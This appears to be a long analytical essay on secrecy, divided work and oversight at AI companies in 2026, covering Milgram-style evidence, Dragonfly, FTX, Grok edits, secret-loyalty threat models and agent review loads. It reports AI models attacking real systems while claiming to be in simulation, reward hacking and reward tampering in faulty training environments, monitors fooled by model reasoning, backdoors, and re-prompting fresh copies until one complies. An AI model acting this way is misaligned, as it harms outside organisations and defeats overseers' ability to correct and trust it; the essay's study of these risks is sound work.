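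Reading the logs more carefully is difficult because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of hacking that the model is supposed to do. Irregular noted that standard monitoring tools flag most of this expected activity, and that a useful monitor has to account for how the particular exercise is designed.

### Would the truth have stopped the models?

The models' instructions falsely said that the target they were told to attack was in a sealed simulation, so they treated everything they found as part of the simulation. At first, Anthropic thought that this false statement explained most of what the models had done. In July the company called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

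In September Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on the beliefs stated in the models' written reasoning. Its researchers had since tested what difference the missing information made by restarting each model partway through its transcript, changing the evidence it was given, and observing what it did next.

The results differed between models. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It had already worked out that the company was real, but had assumed that a real company could be part of the exercise. It did not know which systems it was allowed to attack, and none of the original instructions stated this.

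Mythos 5, by contrast, did not meaningfully change its actions when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. The model therefore had most of the information it needed, and Anthropic concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

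The internal research model deserves less credit for stopping than it received in the first report. When the researchers reran its transcript from various points, it kept attacking the target in most cases.

Missing information explains a good deal of the Opus 4.7 incident but much less of the Mythos 5 incident. Neither model would have reached a real company if the network had been closed, as Anthropic acknowledges. The false statement also caused a problem in Anthropic's later tests of its monitoring tools. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too.

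In guidance for outside testers, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends replacing claims such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". If the claim is false, a model that finds a working connection may conclude that the internet it sees is fake. The instruction applies whether or not the model has access. Similarly, a human operator could follow "don't touch the live database" even if somebody had wrongly told her she was working on a copy.

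### Warnings that stayed where they were

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cited OpenAI's report that an internal team had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the observation as significant, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face nearly two months later.

According to that account, the team made the observation but didn't understand what it meant, or at least didn't explain it to anyone who could act on it. Agents that pass messages to one another may look like an untidy experiment to people who don't know what the agents are working on. It isn't clear whether the team was kept from learning about the other project, didn't know whom to tell, or wasn't worried.

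Casar asked whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic leaving the test networks before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review. He complained that the company had not addressed the question when he first asked it. The answer would help to identify the right remedy. An engineer who saw the traffic and took it for part of the exercise needed to know more about the exercise, but telling staff more would not have helped if nobody was looking.

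### Anthropic's faulty training environments

The faulty tests were separate from training, but Anthropic has also described mistakes in the reinforcement learning environments it uses to train models. Each environment combines a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a grader. A faulty environment may have a grader that the model can fool, or a task that it can complete only by cheating. Training on such environments rewards the model for cheating.

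In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, the model then in training, had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to increase a reward meant to encourage honesty. In this case, the people who saw the symptoms recognised what they meant and were able to act. They rolled back three days of training and changed the environments.

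According to Anthropic, by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated systems reviewed each one and flagged suspicious cases for a person to judge, but faults appeared faster than staff could fix them or filter them out. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide what it is doing. Several wrong settings, in code that had grown messy over time, caused the accident.

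In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required every environment to follow an agreed specification, and asked the people who had made them to test them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs.

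Faulty environments still got through. In some cases the automated monitors correctly flagged an environment and the flag reached a human reviewer, who dismissed it as a false alarm. Anthropic hasn't explained why reviewers dismissed correct flags. They had many to check, and some may not have known enough about a task to tell a clever solution from a cheat. The company's plans suggest both explanations, since it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work more closely with the environments' owners.

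To test the effects of such environments, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its enclosure, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did nothing so severe. The experiment shows that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour when they are concentrated in a model's training. Anthropic suspects that the smaller number that slipped through contributed to the summer's incidents, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

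Anthropic blames the volume of work, old code and imperfect judgement, and nothing in its account suggests that secrecy kept information from its reviewers. A completely open company would have these problems too, although compartments could make them worse by preventing a reviewer from asking an environment's author what a task was supposed to teach.

### The update that testers thought was "off"

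In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, their anger and some very bad ideas. Before the release, some expert testers had warned that the model seemed "off", CNBC reported. OpenAI released the update anyway, withdrew it within days and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

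The people in charge of the release knew about the testers' doubts. They also had favourable results from automated tests and from a small trial whose users liked the new version, and they gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions. Telling more employees about the doubts would not have helped unless one of them had the power to delay the release.

But information was missing here too. OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they had probably weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying the problem. The testers noticed that the model's tone had changed, but they hadn't identified the fault precisely enough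 to weigh it against the favourable results.

OpenAI promised afterwards to let such impressions block a release even when the figures looked good. That promise matters more as employees' worries grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. People who already hold such fears don't need to be given access to restricted information, but they do need someone who can stop a release to take them seriously.

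## Does dividing the work make a harmful project easier to hide?

The faulty tests and training environments of 2026 were mistakes that the companies wanted to find, but someone who runs a harmful project on purpose wants to keep it hidden. This is hard because AI systems take many people to build, and anyone who understands what the project is for may refuse to help, complain to the board or call a journalist. Dividing the work lets the person running the project use other people's labour without telling them its purpose.

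### The chance that somebody objects

Suppose n people understand a project and each would object with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 23 per cent for 5 people and 99 per cent for 100. It passes 50 per cent at 14 people. The same calculation applies to leaks, so a company that tells fewer people about a project makes both leaks and objections less likely, whether the project is honest or not.

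Suppose the project needs 100 people but its leader explains its purpose to only five. If the other 95 never work it out, the chance of an objection falls from 99 per cent to 23 per cent. But if each of the 95 has even a 0.5 per cent chance of working it out and objecting, the chance that at least one of them does is about 38 per cent, which is higher than the chance that one of the five objects. The overall chance of an objection is then 52 per cent. Dividing the work has made an objection much less likely, but the risk to the leader would be lower still if the project needed fewer people.

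### Loyal, suggestible and hopeful colleagues

A leader with something to hide will choose confidants who are unlikely to object. The figure of 5 per cent might be an average over a staff in which half the people would never object and the other half would each object one time in ten. Five people drawn at random from the whole staff would still give a 23 per cent chance of an objection, but five drawn from the half who would never object would give none. Compartments make this selection easy to disguise, because somebody has to decide who gets access anyway. An engineer who is left out can't tell whether she was excluded for security or because she might have objected.

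People also influence one another's decisions about whether to object. In the extreme case, 100 engineers all follow one senior colleague, who has a 5 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that anyone objects is then 5 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if each engineer independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting. The average number of objectors is still five, because all 100 object when she does.

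An employee who sees something wrong may also hope that somebody else will speak up. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people gains B if anyone objects, and whoever objects pays a cost C, such as a damaged career, which is smaller than B. Let q be the probability that each person stays silent. One person's objection makes a difference only if all the others are silent, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. She is therefore torn between speaking and silence when

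C = B × qⁿ⁻¹

In a group of n people, each person stays silent with probability q = (C/B)^(1/(n − 1)), so everybody stays silent with probability (C/B)^(n/(n − 1)). If the loss from objecting (C) is a fifth of what each person would gain from an objection (B), somebody objects 96 per cent of the time in a group of two, 87 per cent in a group of five and 80 per cent in a group of 100. Here, adding people makes an objection slightly less likely.

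Real employees don't calculate like this, and some would object whatever the consequences for themselves. The more such people a group contains, the better the simple formula describes it. The consequences also vary between workplaces, depending partly on whether the law protects the person who objects. But if each employee thinks raising the alarm is someone else's job, a company can't assume a project is safe because hundreds of people know about it.

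### People who only assist

Dividing the work might also lower p, even among people who know what is going on, if they feel that a small contribution isn't really theirs. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes an experiment that volunteers thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing in steps from 15 volts to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers heard him complain, demand to be let out and scream. Of 40 volunteers, 25 continued to 450 volts.

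In another version, the volunteer only read out the questions while somebody else pulled the lever, and 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. According to Milgram, they excused themselves by saying the responsibility belonged to the man at the lever.

The difference between 25 and 37 probably exaggerates the effect of assisting, because the volunteers who assisted also watched a peer obey. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which combines the results of all Milgram's versions, describes them working alongside actors posing as fellow volunteers, one of whom gave the shocks. In another version, such actors urged the volunteer to obey but he pulled the lever himself, and 29 of 40 went to the end. Compared with that version, assisting raised obedience from about 73 per cent to 93 per cent.

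These assistants could hear the screams. Their behaviour suggests that people object less when someone else inflicts the harm, but it doesn't show what happens when people don't know about the harm at all. Other versions come closer to that question, by changing how directly the volunteer experienced the man's suffering:

| Where the man was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts, out of 40 |
|---|---|
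| In the next room, not crying out | 26 |
| In the next room, crying out | 25 |
| In the same room | 16 |
| In the same room, with the volunteer holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 |

Hearing the man's protests made almost no difference, but sitting near him made a large one. This suggests that stating the purpose on a change request may not stop an engineer from doing harm. The people an AI system harms are usually strangers who live far away, and she may never hear from them even if she knows exactly what the change is for.

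In an experiment with Australian students, Kilham and Mann (1974) had some students pass on the experimenter's orders to give shocks and others carry them out. About 54 per cent of those who passed on orders continued to the end, compared with 28 per cent of those who carried them out. Managers and project coordinators in a company also spend much of their time passing on instructions. If the result holds there, the people who know most about why a change was ordered may be less likely to object than the engineer who makes it, who may not know the reason at all.

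When Milgram's volunteers could choose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 used the highest, so they were not looking for a chance to hurt someone. In another version of the experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and 36 of the 40 real volunteers then refused as well. An engineer in a strict compartment may never learn that two people on another part of the project have already refused, and so lose the support of their example.

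### Trusting the person who gives the order

Milgram believed that people let a legitimate authority decide what their actions mean. Some of his critics thought the volunteers in his shock experiments were relying on the experimenter's expertise instead. If a scientist says that the shocks are painful but not dangerous, a person who carries on may be acting more from trust than from obedience.

Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, reviewed this dispute and tried to settle it by showing students a film of one of the obedient volunteers and asking them to rank six explanations of his behaviour. The experimenter's expertise ranked first, just ahead of his right to give orders. The students were guessing about a stranger some thirty years later, so their ranking is weak evidence about the volunteer's own reasons, but both explanations are plausible in a laboratory or a technology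 company.

But Blass also retells a case in which a volunteer's own expertise let him reject the experimenter's reassurance. The man stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks did to people. An engineer who is told that "another team has checked the data" can't use her expertise in this way if the check and its results are in a compartment she can't access.

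Three other psychologists, Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith, proposed that the volunteers weren't simply obedient, but continued when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific mission and stopped when they identified with the man receiving the shocks (Medical Xpress, 2012). They based this on outside raters' judgements of how strongly each version of the experiment would encourage volunteers to identify with either man, not on measurements of what the volunteers felt.

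If they are right, telling people the purpose could make them less likely to object. A harmful request may seem acceptable to someone who thinks it serves a great cause, and AI companies like to hire people who believe in their mission. But these people may also object most strongly when a project goes against that mission.

These experiments can't be used to estimate p for an AI company. Most versions had 40 volunteers and some had only 20. As Haslam and colleagues point out, many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real, and the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep them going. Working on a data file is also very different from hearing a man scream. The results still suggest that p falls when people only assist, and that it depends heavily on what they see their colleagues do.

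### Whose job is it?

Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers about responsibility for the systems they helped build. Such systems usually combine software modules and datasets that many people have worked on. The engineers often felt that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their job or beyond their power to answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as finding that people took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, and potentially ignored harm elsewhere in the chain.

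The engineers' excuse had some merit. Parnas argued for modules on the grounds that programmers shouldn't need to know about the rest of the system, and someone who writes a general tool for recognising objects can't follow every customer who uses it. But everyone else in the chain can make the same excuse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

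Some of those involved may not know there is anything to take responsibility for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, so it never reaches the organisation that uses the finished system. Other risks appear only when several suppliers' components work together.

Widder and Nafus recorded what engineers said about responsibility in general, but didn't test how many would refuse to help with a harmful project. Their interviews also didn't test the effect of secrecy, since an engineer with full access to a project can still decide that its uses are none of her business. Four real cases give a better idea of what people do and how much the secrecy mattered.

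### The labellers of Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. Google was one of the contractors. The software had to learn from labelled images, and The Intercept reported in 2019 that some of the labelling had gone to workers on an online platform called Figure Eight. The workers apparently did not know they were working on a military project.

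The workers could not tell from the task what it was for, because marking the cars in a picture is the same work whether the customer is an army or a parking company.

After Google's part in the project became widely known in early 2018, several thousand of its employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Unlike the labellers, the employees who objected knew what the work was for, could discuss it with thousands of colleagues and would have been expensive to replace.

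The labellers might not have objected if they had known what the work was for. Some might have supported the project, and others couldn't have afforded to turn down the work. People also disagree about whether Maven was harmful, because better object recognition might help an army avoid killing civilians. But the case shows that a company can get a lot of work on a project from people who don't know enough about it to judge it.

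### Dragonfly and the privacy reviewers

Google began work in 2017 on Dragonfly, a version of its search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018 using leaked documents. It reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project.

That was a small fraction of the staff, but still too many people to keep a controversial secret. If 300 people knew and each had a 1 per cent chance of objecting or leaking, there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one would. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they didn't have the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work.

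Later that year, The Intercept published the account of Yonatan Zunger, who had worked on the project's privacy review before leaving the company. He said that the head of Google's operations in China had kept the privacy and security teams out of important discussions and had not wanted them to question his decisions. Google denied that it had cut the review short.

If Zunger was right, the reviewers, unlike the labellers, knew what Dragonfly was for, but managers limited what else they could learn and how much influence they had. They still had some power. The Intercept also reported that the privacy staff hadn't known the developers were studying searches from a Chinese website that Google owned. When the privacy staff found out, they confronted the managers, and the developers lost access to the data, which badly set back the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee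 that the company had ended Dragonfly.

Secrecy delayed the objections by more than a year. Dragonfly might have launched if its managers had needed only ten people, or if the privacy staff had never found out where the data came from.

### The exemption in FTX's code

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also the main owner of the trading firm Alameda Research. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him and another senior engineer, Nishad Singh, to give Alameda special treatment in the exchange's code. Alameda's balance could go below zero, so it could withdraw money it didn't have. Its credit limit eventually reached $65 billion, and it took about $8 billion of customers' money.

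An engineer who came across the exemption could have understood what it said and did without guessing its purpose. Exchanges sometimes give trading firms generous terms for standing ready to buy and sell, and Bankman-Fried's lawyers offered an innocent explanation of this sort. To work out the purpose, she would have needed to know whose money Alameda was withdrawing and what it was doing with it.

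One developer knew about Alameda's debt to FTX's customers months before he learned how their money had been used. Adam Yedidia, a university friend of Bankman-Fried's, testified that by June 2022 he knew the debt was about $8 billion. He was worried enough to ask Bankman-Fried about it, but he resigned only in November, when he learned that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its lenders.

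FTX's leaders relied less on dividing the work than on keeping the secret among a few people who trusted one another, several of whom shared a home. In the formula, both n and p were small. None of them exposed the fraud while it was going on. It came out because a news site published details of Alameda's finances, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. After the collapse, Wang, Singh and others pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution.

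### Two edits to Grok

One person may be able to change an AI system without accomplices. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone because they thought it would help. The company removed it.

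In May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers round the clock. It did not say publicly who had made the change or why.

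On xAI's account, perhaps only one person knew the purpose of each edit in advance. If so, nobody else could have stopped it, because colleagues can't object to a change they haven't seen. Both edits were discovered because they were crude and the public could see the results, and in February people could also read the offending sentence.

The same preference would have been harder to find if somebody had trained it into the weights, because they contain no written instruction to read. Outsiders would also have had trouble telling whether anyone had put it there deliberately. In July 2025, users found that a newer version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A user who saw only the answers could not have known whether that was true.

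### A model with a secret loyalty

Some researchers worry about a far more ambitious version of the Grok edits, in which an insider gives a powerful model a secret loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes how such a model might appear to serve the company, government or army using it while working for someone else. In the worst case, that person could use the model to seize control of a country.

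The report supposes that AI has become much more capable than it was in 2025 and that governments and armed forces depend on it. One compromised system could then do what used to take a large conspiracy, because a company can run many copies of the same model. A conspirator who recruits 1,000 officials risks one of them talking. Copies of a model would all have the same loyalty, so he would not have to recruit them one by one, and he would only have to keep the secret during development.

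Hiding a harmful project is difficult at present. According to Forethought, planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and other people at the company would probably notice. The crude forms of deception that people have trained into models are also easy to discover. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI systems become more sophisticated and take over more of their own development.

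Banerjee and Aarne (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, treat the subject as a security problem. *AI Integrity* defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. Under this definition, a change ordered by a chief executive is still an attack on the model's integrity if it is kept secret from users and the rest of the company, even though the company has in one sense authorised it.

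They distinguish several ways to make a model serve an attacker. The simplest is to give it a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking it about politics many times. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, is harder to find. They consider a sophisticated secret loyalty the most serious long-term danger, because the model would decide for itself when and how to help the attacker, and would try to avoid detection.

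They judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, awareness of their situation and independence to scheme for someone in this way, but might acquire them soon. This is probably less reassuring now, because the models that broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026 pursued goals over long and complicated tasks, although nothing suggests that they were secretly working for anyone.

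Forethought considers senior executives the most dangerous insiders. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign governments are the most likely attackers and call an insider attack only moderately likely, partly because employees who are caught face prosecution. The rankings differ partly because Forethought asks who could use AI to take over a country, while Banerjee and Aarne ask who might tamper with the systems that the US government uses. Neither report has a confirmed case of an executive planting a secret loyalty, so both base their rankings on who would have the motive and opportunity.

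### Do access limits make tampering harder?

Both reports recommend dividing the work as a defence. Forethought wants different teams to control different stages of development, so that nobody can alter the whole process alone. It also wants several people to review all the code. Banerjee and Aarne want separate teams to work on different stages of the filters that remove harmful training data. An insider who understands only one stage would find it harder to get a bad file past the others.

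Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers are a real risk because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives do. This is a serious reply to the worry that compartments help wrongdoers.

But a colleague is less likely to catch a harmful change if she understands only part of it. Suppose an insider needs two other people to approve such a change. If each understands it well enough to have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, he succeeds one time in four. If each sees only a fragment and has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, he succeeds about nine times in ten, even though the company still requires two approvals.

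A company can divide permissions without dividing knowledge to the same degree. It could let only one team edit the training data and only another edit the grader, while letting each see what the other is doing and why. A saboteur in either team would then need an accomplice in the other, or have to deceive somebody who could read the whole plan. But the saboteur would also know more about the checks he had to get past.

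Banerjee and Aarne mention another drawback in a footnote. Dividing knowledge of the filters concentrates power in the few researchers who still understand the whole process. Those researchers are best placed to tamper with it, and few colleagues could recognise what they had done.

Widespread secrecy also makes a harmful project easier to hide. An order without a stated reason stands out at a company where engineers normally hear why a change is being made, but an engineer can infer almost nothing from it if half of all orders come that way. The leader of a harmful project doesn't have to invent a story if he can truthfully say that the work is confidential.

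### Do the limits bind executives?

An ordinary employee who wants access to a compartment has to persuade someone above her, but a chief executive may be able to grant himself access. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who conduct internal reviews. Forethought adds that executives could demand to use a company's most powerful models without monitoring, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks.

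Taking away an executive's password would not be enough to stop them from hiding a harmful project. Bankman-Fried could simply tell his engineers to write the exemption for Alameda. An executive can also approve a new compartment, choose its members and appoint the head of security who guards it. The engineers inside would be following the rules exactly, and their colleagues would have no right to ask about the work.

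Technical controls can help if the person they are meant to stop can't switch them off alone. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of a model's weights as soon as training ends and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. Checking it would reveal whether anyone had replaced the model after training. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty instilled during training, because the fingerprint would have been taken from the compromised model.

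Requiring several people to approve access would restrain an executive only if some of them could refuse without losing their jobs, for example because they answer to an independent board or work for another organisation. Forethought also recommends giving outside auditors access to the training data, the code and the history of changes to it.

Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that this would often mean overcoming resistance from other powerful people, and that many who might abuse power would do so only if it were easy. The second claim is plausible, since most people who would take money from an unlocked till don't break into banks, but nobody has tested whether it holds for the heads of AI companies. Removing a safeguard also warns people only if they find out. A chief executive might avoid the questions that openly cancelling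 a review would attract by moving the project into a compartment the reviewers couldn't enter.

For now, even the most powerful executive needs engineers to prepare the data, run the training and deploy the model. Any engineer who understands what he wants may refuse, and replacing those who do takes time and is likely to raise questions. Forethought is most concerned that he will eventually be able to give the same orders to obedient AI systems.

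## What happens when AI agents make the changes?

An executive at an AI company can already give many of their orders to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by itself by running commands and editing files. The agent is then the operator, and it often knows less about the purpose of a change than an engineer would. The people who approve its work have more to read than they have time to understand.

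### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines of code that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

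Counting lines of code doesn't show who made the decisions. One engineer may specify every function, while another asks for a working feature and accepts whatever comes back. Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which comes closer to showing who decides. This share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure uses a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where no human does. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

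Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work at level 4 without understanding it. Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so it also depends on what staff happened to write down.

The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unpublished results and staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Both figures are very uncertain. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reported that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants (*Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to keep it from competitors, so readers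 have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

### What an agent knows about its task

An agent works from its instructions, the files it opens and the results its tools return. It has no memory of earlier tasks unless somebody gives it notes from them. An engineer who receives the file of conversations about companies can ask one of the lawyers about it, or remember that the same executive made an odd request last spring. An agent may receive only the file and a sentence saying that the lawyers asked for it, which anyone able to write its instructions could have written.

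A stated reason may not be evidence that a change is harmless. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers presented their work to the model as harmless tasks. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a harmless change give a respectable reason, and 90 per cent of people with a harmful one do. A respectable reason then multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. A reason should reassure the agent only if a dishonest person would have trouble supplying it, as with an approval recorded in a system that the requester can't edit.

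An agent may also know nothing about what other agents are doing. Raj reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One might edit a grader to deduct points for long answers while another moves safety warnings to the end of the training examples, and neither would necessarily learn of the other's edit. Two engineers making these edits might have found out by chance. Anthropic quotes an employee who said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", which people lose when they ask Claude for help instead.

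Each agent therefore works in something like its own compartment, even at a company with no secrecy rules. Someone could divide up a harmful project without codewords or access lists by giving each piece to a separate agent. If a company let its agents search project plans, messages and one another's changes, they would have a better chance of working out what a change is for. But anyone who tricked or hijacked one of them would also be able to see across projects, which is what need-to-know exists to prevent.

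Better information doesn't always change what an agent does. When Anthropic replayed its 2026 testing incidents with clearer clues, one model went ahead with its attack much less often, while another hardly changed its behaviour.

### The "many hands" argument

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing the values and character it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic argues that people who try to seize or keep power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and employees, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. If AI can do their work, this check may disappear. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request.

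How well objections work as a check depends partly on whether those making the changes decide independently. If 100 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, at least one almost certainly will. A hundred copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy accepts a request, the rest probably will too. The constitution says that the choices of copies are highly correlated. This correlation can also help. A leader with something to hide can pick five loyal engineers from a large staff, but he can't pick out loyal copies of a model that reliably refuses.

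He can, however, keep asking. An engineer who refuses will remember the request and may mention it to a colleague. If an agent refuses, he can start a fresh copy that has no memory of the first attempt. Suppose each copy refuses 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 copies complies is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

He will probably do better than this if he rewords the request each time. The company could count refusals and investigate repeated ones, but only if he doesn't control the records.

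Human workers can also make a project public, as happened with Google's Dragonfly when somebody leaked documents. Under the constitution, Claude can decline a task and raise concerns with the people it is working for, but for now it should essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. That limit is reasonable for a system that may have misunderstood a fragment of a project, but it also means that the person who made the request may be the only one who learns of a refusal.

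The argument is also weak because the people whom the model's refusals are supposed to restrain may be able to retrain it. Anyone who can train a secret loyalty into a model can also remove its inclination to refuse them.

### Refusing with a fragment of the context

A model willing to refuse still has to recognise when it should. The constitution advises Claude to follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. By that standard, an agent should add the file of conversations about companies to the training run, because the answers are polite and accurate and a company could easily have a good reason for wanting them. That decision is wrong if the executive ordered the file, but an agent that refused every such file would mostly be blocking legitimate requests from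 lawyers.

When harmful changes are rare, wrong refusals can far outnumber right ones. Suppose agents make a million changes, of which 100 are harmful, and refuse whenever they see a clue found in half of harmful changes and 5 per cent of harmless ones. They will stop 50 harmful changes and about 50,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 wrong refusals for every right one. That might be worthwhile if each harmful change would help someone take over a country. For ordinary harms, the company would soon switch the refusals off.

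Anthropic is one example of how rarely a company interrupts its agents. Its online monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. According to Raj, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 20,000. If it had blocked 5 per cent, it would have stopped the agents more than 50 million times.

Wrong refusals can also make agents less well informed. An engineer whose request is refused will reword it, and may learn to leave out the detail that triggered the refusal. If mentioning that a data file concerns a criminal investigation leads to refusals, people will stop mentioning it, including those with nothing to hide.

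An agent can ask a question instead of refusing, which is less disruptive if somebody is there to answer. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic already spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The person who answers will also often be the one who gave the order.

Agents can judge a change more easily when the instructions themselves look wrong. An order to add a file, switch off the logging and hide the change from reviewers is suspicious whatever the file contains, and the constitution treats concealment as a sign that a use of power may be illegitimate. But concealment is a weaker sign at a company where secrecy is normal, for an agent as much as for an engineer.

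### What happened to review when output doubled

If agents can't reliably judge what their changes are for, the people who approve those changes have to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this approval at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for approval) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed with the help of AI.

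The company achieved the doubling it wanted, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

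The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
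| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

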